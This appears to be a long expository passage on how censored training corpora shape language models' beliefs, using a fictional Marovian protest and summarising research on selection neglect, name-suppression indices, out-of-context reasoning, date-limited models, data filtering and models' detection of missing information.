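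An outside source can narrow the range. Suppose a foreign agency covered 10 of the 40 unreported marches and found violence at 7. The total number of violent marches must then lie between 13 and 43. If the agency chose its 10 marches at random, the best estimate is that 28 of the 40 were violent, or 34 of all 100. If it chose marches where it expected violence, we can rely only on the range.

The textbook recommends much the same for data that are missing not at random. It suggests finding more information about the causes, or calculating the answer under several assumptions to see how much it changes. The table of probabilities for the Oresk march is a small example of the second approach. But both approaches work only if the reasoner knows that something is missing. Without the permit office's list, a reader of the 60 reports has no reason to think there were 100 marches and can't put an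 upper limit on how many were violent. Most of what a model knows about Marovia is like the 60 reports without the list.

### When the censor also hides the censorship

The Bayesian calculation started from a probability of censorship. A person might estimate that probability from relatives abroad or a blocked website, but a model estimates it from its training corpus, which the same censor may have cleaned.

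If Marovia's government removes reports of its censorship along with reports of the march, a model trained on Marovian text may put the probability of censorship near zero. It will then interpret the silence as if the press were free and give the march a probability of 0.02, when a reasoner who knew about the censorship would give it almost 0.30. Careful censorship removes both the evidence of the event and the reason to distrust the silence. The model could even apply Goldberg's inference to censorship itself and conclude from the lack of reports about it that the press is free, although censorship is one of the subjects a censored press covers worst.

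The problem has no general solution. If two histories would have produced exactly the same corpus, a reasoner can't use the corpus to tell them apart and has only its prior to rely on. In practice, few governments manage to make a censored corpus identical to an uncensored one. Many publish their censorship rules, as China does in its standards for training data, and a large web corpus usually contains text that the government doesn't control. Free newspapers also often complain about restrictions on the press, so if a national press never mentioned the subject, that silence alone would be suspicious.

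Outside text helps only if the reasoner believes it, so Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers is useful here. In an epistemic bubble, people lack relevant information because some voices are missing. Nguyen names state censorship as one possible cause and uses Goldberg's idea of coverage to explain the problem. The sources may all be honest, but together they leave too much out. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust outsiders, so they may hear the other side regularly and still dismiss it.

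Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Exposure to the missing information can burst a bubble, because its members have no particular reason to reject what they hear. In an echo chamber, exposure may backfire. Nguyen cites the philosopher Endre Begby, who describes how a leader can warn followers in advance that outsiders will deny some claim. When the denial comes, it no longer persuades the followers, and it confirms the leader's prediction.

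A corpus that merely omits the Lantern March is a bubble. If it also contains a thousand articles warning that foreign reporters invent stories of police violence, it is closer to an echo chamber. When a model trained on this corpus is given a foreign account of the march, it might already have an explanation for why the account exists. In Bayesian terms, a report that foreigners would have written whether or not the police used force is no evidence of force. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on a belief about foreign reporters that came from the government.

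Suspicion can produce an echo chamber too. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that children were being held captive in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer went in with a rifle, found no children and surrendered. Users of the online forum where the theory had spread decided that he was a paid actor and that the conspiracy was therefore real. A model that had learned to attribute every gap to censorship could make the same sort of error, treating one silence as proof when it favours censorship by only 1.39 to 1.

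Nguyen is pessimistic about detecting an echo chamber from inside. He imagines a teenager who grew up in one and investigates new sources diligently, but judges them by beliefs she got from the echo chamber. Her early education determines what she ends up believing, even if she eventually sees all the evidence everyone else sees. Nguyen's remedy, a "social epistemic reboot", is to suspend all background beliefs and start again, giving every source the same provisional trust. He concedes that this may be psychologically impossible, and that someone inside an echo chamber would see no reason to try it. Derek Black, who was brought up to lead American white nationalists, did something similar over several years, but only after befriending a Jewish fellow student who had won Black's trust.

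The comparison with a model is imperfect. Nguyen's teenager gives too much weight to what she learned first, whereas text from late in training tends to affect a model more than earlier text. A developer can also carry out the reboot by training a new model on a different mixture of sources. The model can't do this itself, because its beliefs about which sources to trust are stored in the same weights as everything else it learned.

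### How people handle selected evidence

People often fail to correct for missing information even when they know exactly how it went missing. Researchers call this selection neglect. The economist Benjamin Enke measured it in a laboratory at the University of Bonn (*What You See Is All There Is*, 2020).

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only when it needed them to make up a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

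In one task, a participant who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, or the computer would have shown them. Each was therefore 50, 70 or 90, and 70 is the best guess. Including two 70s lowers the estimated average to 110.

The 74 participants in this group gave a median answer of 120. Another 38 saw the same numbers, but the computer also showed them a 70 for each hidden low number and a 130 for each hidden high one. Their median was 110. The first group could have worked out these extra numbers themselves, so arithmetic alone can't explain the difference. On a scale from 0 (fully correcting for the hidden numbers) to 1 (ignoring them), the first group scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the second across all eight tasks.

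Few people consistently corrected halfway, although the median of 120 might give that impression. About half of the participants who faced the selection problem in its main versions followed a recognisable rule in at least three of their eight answers. Of these, Enke found that 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers entirely.

Enke then tested whether people found the correction too hard or never thought of making it. In one version, the computer chose the hidden numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct, and participants only had to count each hidden number as 100. Many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. In another version, an on-screen reminder about the numbers participants could not see cut neglect by about half. Using simpler numbers also reduced neglect, even though it made the hidden numbers no easier to work out. These results suggest that many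 people didn't think of the missing numbers. Practice did not reduce neglect among participants who first completed six tasks and learned the right answer after each round.

Enke's participants knew the selection rule, but readers of a censored press seldom do. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, studied what happens when the rule is unclear. Each participant had an urn of 100 red and blue balls, and it was equally likely that 10, 40 or 60 of them were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, returning each one before drawing the next. It showed the participant every red ball it drew but, on average, only one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many balls in the urn were red and stated how confident she was.

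Three groups of 62 students received different instructions. If people had corrected for the hidden balls, they should have guessed 60 red about a third of the time.

| What participants knew | Share of guesses that said 60 red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some balls were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |

Knowing the rule removed the bias, at least on average. A warning that some balls were hidden made little difference. Each group had only one session, so differences between sessions could explain some of the variation, but the gap between the group that knew the rule and the others is large.

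The participants also had good evidence that something was wrong, because they knew that no urn held more than 60 red balls. Under this rule, even an urn with 40 red balls produces a display that is about 87% red. As the rounds went by, such samples became almost impossible to explain by fair drawing, yet participants grew more confident. Those given no warning or only a vague one were as confident as those who knew the rule. The researchers did not pay people for accurate confidence ratings, so the ratings are less reliable than the guesses.

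The two studies seem to disagree about whether knowing the rule is enough to correct for selection. The most likely explanation is that Enke's task was harder. His participants had to reconstruct particular numbers and average them, while participants in the urn study chose among three options. López-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that people correct for selection only when they know the rule and the inference is simple.

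Censors usually don't publish their rules in detail, and the rules usually aren't simple to apply. Readers of a censored press are most like the second group in the urn study, who knew that something was hidden but not what. Experiments on language models are needed to learn whether they make the same mistake. Still, the students' results give reason to doubt that a general warning about censorship, in a prompt or in a model's own answer, would do much to correct the beliefs that follow it.

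## Traces that removed material leaves behind

A censor who deletes the reports of an event rarely deletes everything that depended on the event. Historians have used what remained to find people whom a government tried to erase. A language model could in principle learn from the same kind of traces, if training lets it combine clues from different documents.

### Names that drop out of print

As the painter Marc Chagall became famous in the 1910s and 1920s, his name grew more common in both English and German books. It continued to grow more common in English books but almost disappeared from German ones under the Nazis, who banned the work of Jewish artists. In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) found his full name only once in German books from 1936 to 1944, and nearly 100 times in those from 1946 to 1954.

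They had counted words in 5,195,769 books scanned by Google, about 4% of all books ever published. To look for other victims, they gave thousands of people a suppression index: how often a name appears in German books of 1933 to 1945, divided by how often one would expect it to. The expected figure comes from the years before and after. In their supplement, Michel and colleagues place the average for 1925–33 at the year 1929 and the average for 1955–65 at 1960, draw a straight line between them, and read off the value for 1939. That amounts to

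$$s = \frac{f_{1933\text{–}45}}{E}, \qquad E = \frac{21}{31}\,f_{1925\text{–}33} + \frac{10}{31}\,f_{1955\text{–}65}$$

where each *f* is the name's average share of all the words printed in those years. The earlier period counts about twice as much because 1939 is closer to 1929 than to 1960.

Suppose a painter's name appears 31 times per billion words before the Nazis took power and 62 times per billion in 1955–65. The expected figure is 21 + 20 = 41. If the name appears 5 times per billion under the Nazis, the index is 5/41, or 0.12. Pablo Picasso actually scored 0.12. The architect Walter Gropius scored 0.16, and Hermann Maas, a Protestant minister who helped many Jews flee, scored below 0.01.

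Including the later period helps to avoid mistaking an ordinary decline in fame for suppression, since someone who was going out of fashion anyway would also have a low figure for 1955–65. But if a ban did lasting damage to a reputation, the expected figure is too low and the index understates the suppression.

In German, 9.8% of the people scored below one fifth. Another 1.5% scored above five, and many of these were Nazis or their supporters. In English, fewer than 1% fell at either extreme. The German collection has only about a tenth as many words as the English one, so its scores are noisier. But noise should raise scores as well as lower them, and most of the extreme German scores are low.

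Michel and colleagues gave the 50 lowest-scoring and 50 highest-scoring names to a guide at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, who didn't know the scores. She judged that the Nazis had suppressed 36 of these people, 29 of whom had low scores. She thought 27 had benefited from the regime, 25 of whom had high scores. The researchers report this as agreement of 81% and 93%, which leaves out the 37 people she put in neither group. She counted 29 of the 50 lowest scorers as victims and 19 as not obviously affected. Some of the 19 may be victims she had never heard of, but a low score is still little more than a reason to look someone up.

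### What the count depends on

The method needs accurate dates. Libraries often date every volume of a journal by its first issue, so a 1955 article on Chagall can appear in the records under 1935 and fill the gap. In a sample of 100 unfiltered books, 27 had dates that were wrong by more than five years. After Michel and colleagues removed as many journals and other serials as they could, the error rate in a sample of English books was 5.8%.

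The index also needs data from years without censorship. The researchers dropped anyone whose name appeared fewer than 5 times per billion words in 1925–33, because the scores of rarer names are unreliable. The index therefore can't find a young writer whom the ban kept from ever becoming known. It also misses people whom everyone forgot, because the names came from Wikipedia biographies. Where a government is still censoring, there is no later uncensored period to use.

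Finally, it needs a reference corpus, a second collection of text that the same censor didn't control. Without the English books for comparison, the drop in mentions of Chagall could reflect a change of taste, or wartime publishers having less room for painters. Michel and colleagues show similar contrasts for Trotsky in Russian and Tiananmen Square in Chinese.

Even with all three, the index would miss many victims. The researchers also tracked people on the Nazis' blacklists. Mentions fell by 76% for philosophers and 60% for political writers, but by only 27% for literary authors. For historians they fell by 9%, far too little to produce an index of one fifth.

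A language model can't use the method on itself, because it has no copy of its corpus to count names in. It could list what it recalls about a painter year by year, in German and then in English. But for a minor painter in 1937, it would probably recall very little in either language, whether or not the painter had been banned.

### Clues inside a censored text

Some traces don't require counting. Suppose Marovia's censor deletes every report of the Lantern March and stops there. A careful reader of the remaining text might notice several oddities:

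- Forty encyclopedia pages link to an entry on a woman named Ilse Varn, but the entry doesn't exist.
- In May 1994 the Oresk council bans the sale of paper lanterns and pays to replace 300 windows. Nobody explains why.
- A minister denies a rumour that no newspaper has printed.
- Twelve newspapers describe the same April evening as "calm and orderly", in identical sentences.

Each clue has an innocent explanation. Citizen Lab's comparison of Chinese encyclopedias showed that entries are often missing for mundane reasons, though a missing page with forty links to it is stranger than one with none. Paper lanterns are a fire risk. Newspapers print identical sentences when they use the same news agency. The clues are more persuasive together because they concern the same town in the same few weeks, and an innocent explanation for one does not explain the others.

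A more thorough censor would also delete the council's decisions and the forty links. That takes a lot of work and creates new gaps, such as council minutes that skip from item 6 to item 9. It would be easier to invent a cause. If the newspapers report that a lantern started a fire in April, the ban and the windows both make sense and nothing seems to be missing. The reader could then discover the censorship only from a contradiction, for example if the fire brigade recorded no fire that month.

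Even careful filtering leaves a good deal behind. The best evidence comes from researchers who build date-limited models, which train only on text from before a fixed year. These researchers have no wish to mislead anyone. They have to remove every trace of later years, and they publish what they missed. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a classical Chinese model meant to be trained on nothing written after 1840. Liu deleted paragraphs that contained the names of later emperors' reigns, modern publishers or modern scholars. A search for the same names then found almost nothing, but Liu notes that this confirms only that the deletion rules ran.

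Liu next searched for signs that the rules had not used. The search found prefaces dated only by the traditional sixty-year calendar, at least four whole books that seem too late, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. Likewise, a corpus that looks clean to a censor checking it against a list of banned words may not look clean to someone using a different list.

### Can training connect the clues?

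A person who reads about the lantern ban and the broken windows in one afternoon may connect them, but a language model learns about them from separate documents, perhaps with millions of others in between. To connect them, the model would need out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread across training documents when none of those facts are in the prompt.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a model can work out a dangerous fact from hints left in the training data after a developer deletes the fact itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, by giving the finished models a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples.

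In the best-known experiment, the researchers gave code names such as "City 50337" to five large cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training examples gave only the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city narrows the location to at most two points, and a distance from a third usually identifies it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors so that the model couldn't just match a distance it had memorized.

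After about 5,000 examples for each city, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time when asked which city a code stood for. It could also use the answer to choose a typical food of the coded city, giving the right dish a probability of 57% on average, even though the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unnamed city. The researchers therefore measured how often each answer came up when they asked about the wrong code name, and the fine-tuned models consistently beat that baseline. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when they put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling a list of distances and working them out when asked.

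GPT-3.5 did less well on other tasks. It could often write down a simple arithmetic rule after training on its inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated rules. One task is particularly relevant to censorship because it had no code names. Each training example followed one of two hidden rules, and nothing in the text indicated that there were two. GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than the baseline did, but it still scored poorly.

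A code name makes the puzzle much easier because it labels thousands of distances as belonging to one thing. A censor provides no such label, so nothing in the lantern ban or the glazier's bill marks them as evidence about the same missing event. Treutlein and colleagues warn that real training data is more varied than their examples and full of irrelevant documents, although they think the variety might also help.

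Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recover missing content. A model that answers "Paris" has recovered the name, but the researchers never asked whether somebody had hidden it. Nothing in the training examples distinguished a concealed name from an ordinary catalogue number. Similarly, a model could infer that a crowd broke windows in Oresk without noticing that the newspapers should have reported it.

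### Out-of-context reasoning since 2025

Later experiments come closer to showing that models can describe their own training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes one in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could say "The code I write is insecure". *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a similar result, in which models trained to choose risky options described themselves as risky. In both cases, the models described habits they had learned in training. Deleting a report gives a model no such habit, but flooding might. A model trained on thousands of scripted articles could learn to praise the government and then to say that it does, as the models in these experiments described their own habits.

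Models can also adopt the character of their sources without reporting it. In another experiment summarized in the 2026 paper, researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave more generally as though it were in the nineteenth century. Something similar may have happened to the version of Llama that called China a democracy after training on scripted news.

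Attributing a gap to a censor requires abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for the evidence. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a version of this. After learning facts about several fictitious chatbots, GPT-4o could infer which of them had produced sample answers in its training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. By analogy, a model that had read how Marovia's press office writes might recognize the office's work in an unsigned article. Deletion is harder to detect because there is no article to recognize.

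*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about any such inference. In its experiments on five language models, the same process produced both correct conclusions and invented ones. The models learned to associate ideas that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. A model that had read a lot about censored protests could therefore come to associate every poorly documented protest with censorship. It would be right about Oresk but wrong about a march that was poorly documented because hardly anyone attended.

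### How surprise reveals a cutoff

To learn how a gap in training data affects a model, researchers need to know where the gap is. Date-limited models are useful for this because their training data should contain nothing from after the cutoff year.

One way to look for the gap is to measure surprise. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. A word with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has three. Researchers add up the bits for a passage and divide by its length in bytes, which for English is roughly the number of characters. A 100-character sentence with a total of 160 bits scores 1.6 bits per byte.

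In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured the surprise of a model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English when given nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

They also trained a "modern twin" on web text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, their list of released models, the twin has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, so that others can make controlled comparisons. The twin did better than talkie on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest. The pair falls short of the full counterfactual test because talkie's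 text differs from the twin's in much more than the missing years.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. The paper compares it with other date-limited models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines.

| Model | Text ends | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff |
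|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |

A modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise across the same centuries, which suggests that the rise doesn't occur just because recent events are harder to predict. Surprise starts to climb a little before the cutoff, so the curves don't mark it exactly. Families of models with several cutoffs may help separate the effect of the cutoff date from other factors. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on text from before 1918, mentions one such family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

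Asking the models questions reveals the gap much less clearly. Luo and colleagues asked about 1,744 of the events and had another model judge whether each answer contained anything correct that wasn't already in the question. Talkie's chat version gave such answers for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% after it. For one of TypewriterLM's chat versions, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%.

A model's failure to recall an event is therefore only weak evidence that the event happened after its cutoff. Talkie is about 2.1 times as likely to fail on an event after the cutoff as on one before it, and TypewriterLM about 1.2 times as likely. These events were important enough for Wikipedia's timelines, and the evidence would be weaker for a minor event such as a provincial march.

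### A hole in the middle

A cutoff removes everything after a certain year, but a censor usually removes something from the middle. Liu's experiments with Chinese court records are closer to censorship.

Liu trained two small models on nearly the same text. One model's text also included the court records of the last Qing emperors, which begin in 1821, and 113 other late books. These additions made up 2.7% of the text. Liu measured both models' surprise at two later histories that neither had trained on, one of which narrates the Qing dynasty year by year. For every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, their surprise differed by no more than about 2%. For the 1820s, surprise was 7% higher for the model without the extra material, and from the 1840s on it was 10% to 20% higher.

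A mistake in an earlier version of the larger corpus allowed an even better comparison. Liu had left out the records of two emperors, covering 1821 to 1861, but included later records. Events of the 1820s to 1850s were 5% to 10% more surprising to the model trained on this version than to the one trained on the complete corpus. For every other decade, the difference was within 3%. Liu had also sampled the rest of the text differently for the two versions, so the missing records may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone using these results to look for a gap in the records would have found the right period.

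That person would have needed both the complete model for comparison and a history compiled from the missing records. Liu warns against reading much into one model's curve, because an older Chinese model, trained on different texts and with no known cutoff, produced a curve of similar shape. Liu also points out that a base model, which has had no post-training, cannot report its own cutoff. Researchers calculate surprise from outside the model, and these experiments don't show that a model can use it to answer a question about its training data.

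### What slips past a filter

Talkie's training data was meant to contain nothing from after 1930, but the model can still produce some details of the Second World War, the division of Germany after it, and the United Nations. The output of a smaller, earlier version included Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and a list of laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues explain that later facts can get into the training data through documents with the wrong date, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

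Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 apparently came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An early version's description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably came from a volume of the House of Representatives' journal that mentions the act. The journal began in 1789. The library had given every volume in both series the date of the first. Michel and colleagues had to correct for the same practice when they counted names.

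Neither source is an obvious place to look for political news, and political censorship could fail in the same way. A Marovian censor who reads every newspaper may never open the mining yearbook that blames a fall in coal output on arrests in Oresk. A model can learn a surprising amount from small remnants. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, GPT-2, an early model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from the occasional phrases quoted in them.

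A model that reproduces leaked material may still not notice the gap in its training data. In the published example, the early version of talkie answers confidently about Roosevelt and doesn't mention how odd it is to know the laws of 1935 when almost everything else in its training text stops at 1930.

### Models trained without a dangerous subject

Safety researchers have removed a single subject from a corpus and kept the rest, which resembles political censorship more than a date limit does. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without text on dangerous biology showed no measurable decline in other knowledge, but they did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all the options, though that may reflect test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right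 on the original version of the test, which has four options per question.

The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the missing facts into the prompt, so a gap in training doesn't stop a model from understanding the missing material when it is supplied. It is less clear whether a filter could remove a single event as cleanly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and it lists filtering errors among the practical obstacles.

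*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical words from models' training text, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell medical words from others. The probe worked almost as well on the filtered models as on an unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models got larger. But it did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. The paper's explanation is that the filtered models distinguish words they were trained on from words they weren't, but represent little of what the unfamiliar words mean.

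A subject missing from the training data can leave a detectable mark inside a model, but the mark doesn't show why the subject is missing. The researchers, not the model, found the mark, using a classifier they had trained on labelled examples.

Post-training can use the trace that filtering leaves to teach a model what to refuse. The researchers trained several versions of a model to refuse medical questions and answer all others, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The version trained without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the version trained on unfiltered data, and was not noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. A version trained with whole documents filtered out refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

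In the more successful version, the filter replaced each word it removed with a placeholder, like the black bars on a redacted page. The placeholders may not explain the success, because another version could read the medical words during training but never learned to predict them, and it also kept the two kinds of question apart. Newspaper censors mostly delete whole articles and leave no black bars, so their work is more like the document filter. The model trained with that filter was the worst at telling the missing subject from everything else.

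## Do models notice what they were never shown?

To recognize a gap in its training data, a model would need to spot omissions, tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, judge how often a name should have appeared, and describe its own training. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

### Finding what is missing from a text

The easiest test gives a model the complete text and the cut one together. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). They showed 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A short program could solve this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, a measure that falls when a model overlooks deleted lines or lists lines that weren't deleted.

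Additions were much easier to find. When the researchers inserted sentences from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the reason is attention, the mechanism by which most language models move information from one part of a text to another. Each token has a key, which is a list of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and draws most heavily on the best matches. A deleted line has no tokens, so it has no key to match. To test this explanation, the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker also shows where a line is missing.

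Attention can encode the absence of some words. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that the word "twitter" suppresses by drawing attention away from another word. When the feature is active, it implicitly encodes that "twitter" is absent. But this works for one word in one context, and a model trained on censored data wouldn't have learned which word to expect.

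Newer models do much better on the simple tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making benchmarks easier to reproduce, reran AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On pull requests, it scored 44.7 with the original prompt and 23.4 with a more general one. It found over 90% of the missing lines with both prompts, but it listed 13 to 26 lines per test when fewer than four were missing. The AbsenceBench website still ranks only the original 14 models. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet, so the poems and number sequences are probably no longer hard for them.

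To find a gap in its own training data, a model would have to work out what should be there. That is closer to a task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Some doctors use software that writes a consultation note from a transcript, and a second model, the judge, checks the note for errors. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, with one clean and one flawed note in each. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one.

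Each judge was measured by how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not fix this. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two methods built on this idea caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes.

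A user who wants to know whether a model's knowledge of Oresk has gaps would probably do better to have the model list things that must have happened there, such as elections, verdicts and football seasons, and then try to recall each one. Unlike the question "Is anything missing?", a list gives the model specific facts to check. The judges still had an advantage over such a model because they could read the transcript.

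### Mistaking a partial record for a complete one

A model that finds something missing still has to judge whether its sources would have included it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with documents in the prompt. In one example, the model is given a list of paper titles and asked whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. No title on the list contains the phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search.

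The researchers wrote 2,500 pairs of questions like this, with each pair differing only in what the text conveyed about the list's coverage. They tested three fairly small models. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" to 37% to 76% of the questions whose correct answer was "unknown".

Of the tests here, this one comes closest to testing whether models share the selection neglect that Enke found in people. In half of the pairs, one record is complete and the other is partial. The table shows how often the models answered correctly for both members of such a pair, after the researchers had explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

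| Model | Text states the coverage | Only the type of source implies it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4% | 6.4% |

The models made almost no mistakes when the text stated whether a record was complete, but when they had to infer this from the kind of source, they usually treated both the complete and the partial record as complete. A censored archive seldom carries a notice that it is partial, so a model trained on one would usually have to make this inference. Larger models may be better at it, and some of the hints may have been too subtle to expect a model to notice them.

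Models also fill gaps unless told not to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 received reference material that covered only part of each question. It made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts left out. After the researchers added one sentence telling it to stay within the material, it made none. So the model could identify what the material covered, but it didn't limit its answers to that by default.

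Stronger models make this mistake too, though some rarely do. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test that cut off the second half of a user's last message. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without mentioning that important information might be missing. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate, 8%.

An instruction to stay within the material works because the model can reread the material, which it can't do with its training corpus.

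### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Models carry a signal of whether they know a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to something a person can identify. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

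One feature was active mostly for known names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and another mostly for unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. Similar features were also more active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

These features influence what a model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly every question about unfamiliar names and even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Both features were already in the base model, so pretraining alone had produced them, and post-training seems to have put them to use.

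This is good evidence for the second level of recognition. When such a model replies that it doesn't know who somebody is, the reply can depend on a real internal state rather than being a hedge copied from human writing. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that a signal about names doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

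The signal doesn't show why a name is unfamiliar. The misspelling, the invented film and the new songs were unfamiliar for different reasons, yet all tended to activate it. A painter whose name a censor had removed would presumably activate it too. Flooding might have the opposite effect by making the march a familiar subject.

Better calibration would not enable a model to recognize censorship. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Suppose it answers questions about the Lantern March and about a village procession with 20% confidence, and gets one in five right on each subject. It is perfectly calibrated on both, but its confidence does not indicate which one was censored.

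### Estimating how often a name appeared

A more precise signal would show how often a name appeared in training, not just whether the model recognizes it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate that frequency from a model's internal representations.

They studied how models complete facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". The calculation runs through many layers, but for some types of fact a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

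$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **s** is the list of numbers that represents the subject, Miles Davis, in a middle layer of the model. **o** is the list from which the model produces the object, "trumpet". The matrix *W* and the list **b** are the same for every musician, and the researchers calculated them from eight examples of each type of fact.

They then counted how often about 10,000 names and other terms appeared in the published training text of OLMo, a language model. The formula tended to work better for types of fact whose subjects and objects appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. In the larger of two OLMo models, it became reliable once the pairs appeared together about 1,000 times on average.

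The researchers then trained a separate statistical model to estimate a term's frequency in the training data from how well the formula worked for it. For objects such as "trumpet", the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, even for types of fact the statistical model had not seen. Estimates based on the language model's own confidence and accuracy were barely better than guessing. The method also carried over to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus, and 65% of the estimates there were within a factor of ten.

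An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is too coarse to detect most censorship. Pablo Picasso's suppression index of 0.12 corresponds to roughly an eightfold drop in mentions, which is within that margin of error. Individual estimates can also be off by much more. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the method estimated 5,826 appearances with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

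The method also could not reliably estimate how often two terms appeared together. This matters because a censor may let newspapers mention a general freely but never in connection with a massacre, which would make the combination rare without making his name any less common.

Researchers make these estimates, not the model itself, using a tool they first trained on a corpus whose contents they could count. The result shows that the weights contain some information about frequency, but not that a model can use that information when a user asks what is missing.

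### Models that predict their own behaviour
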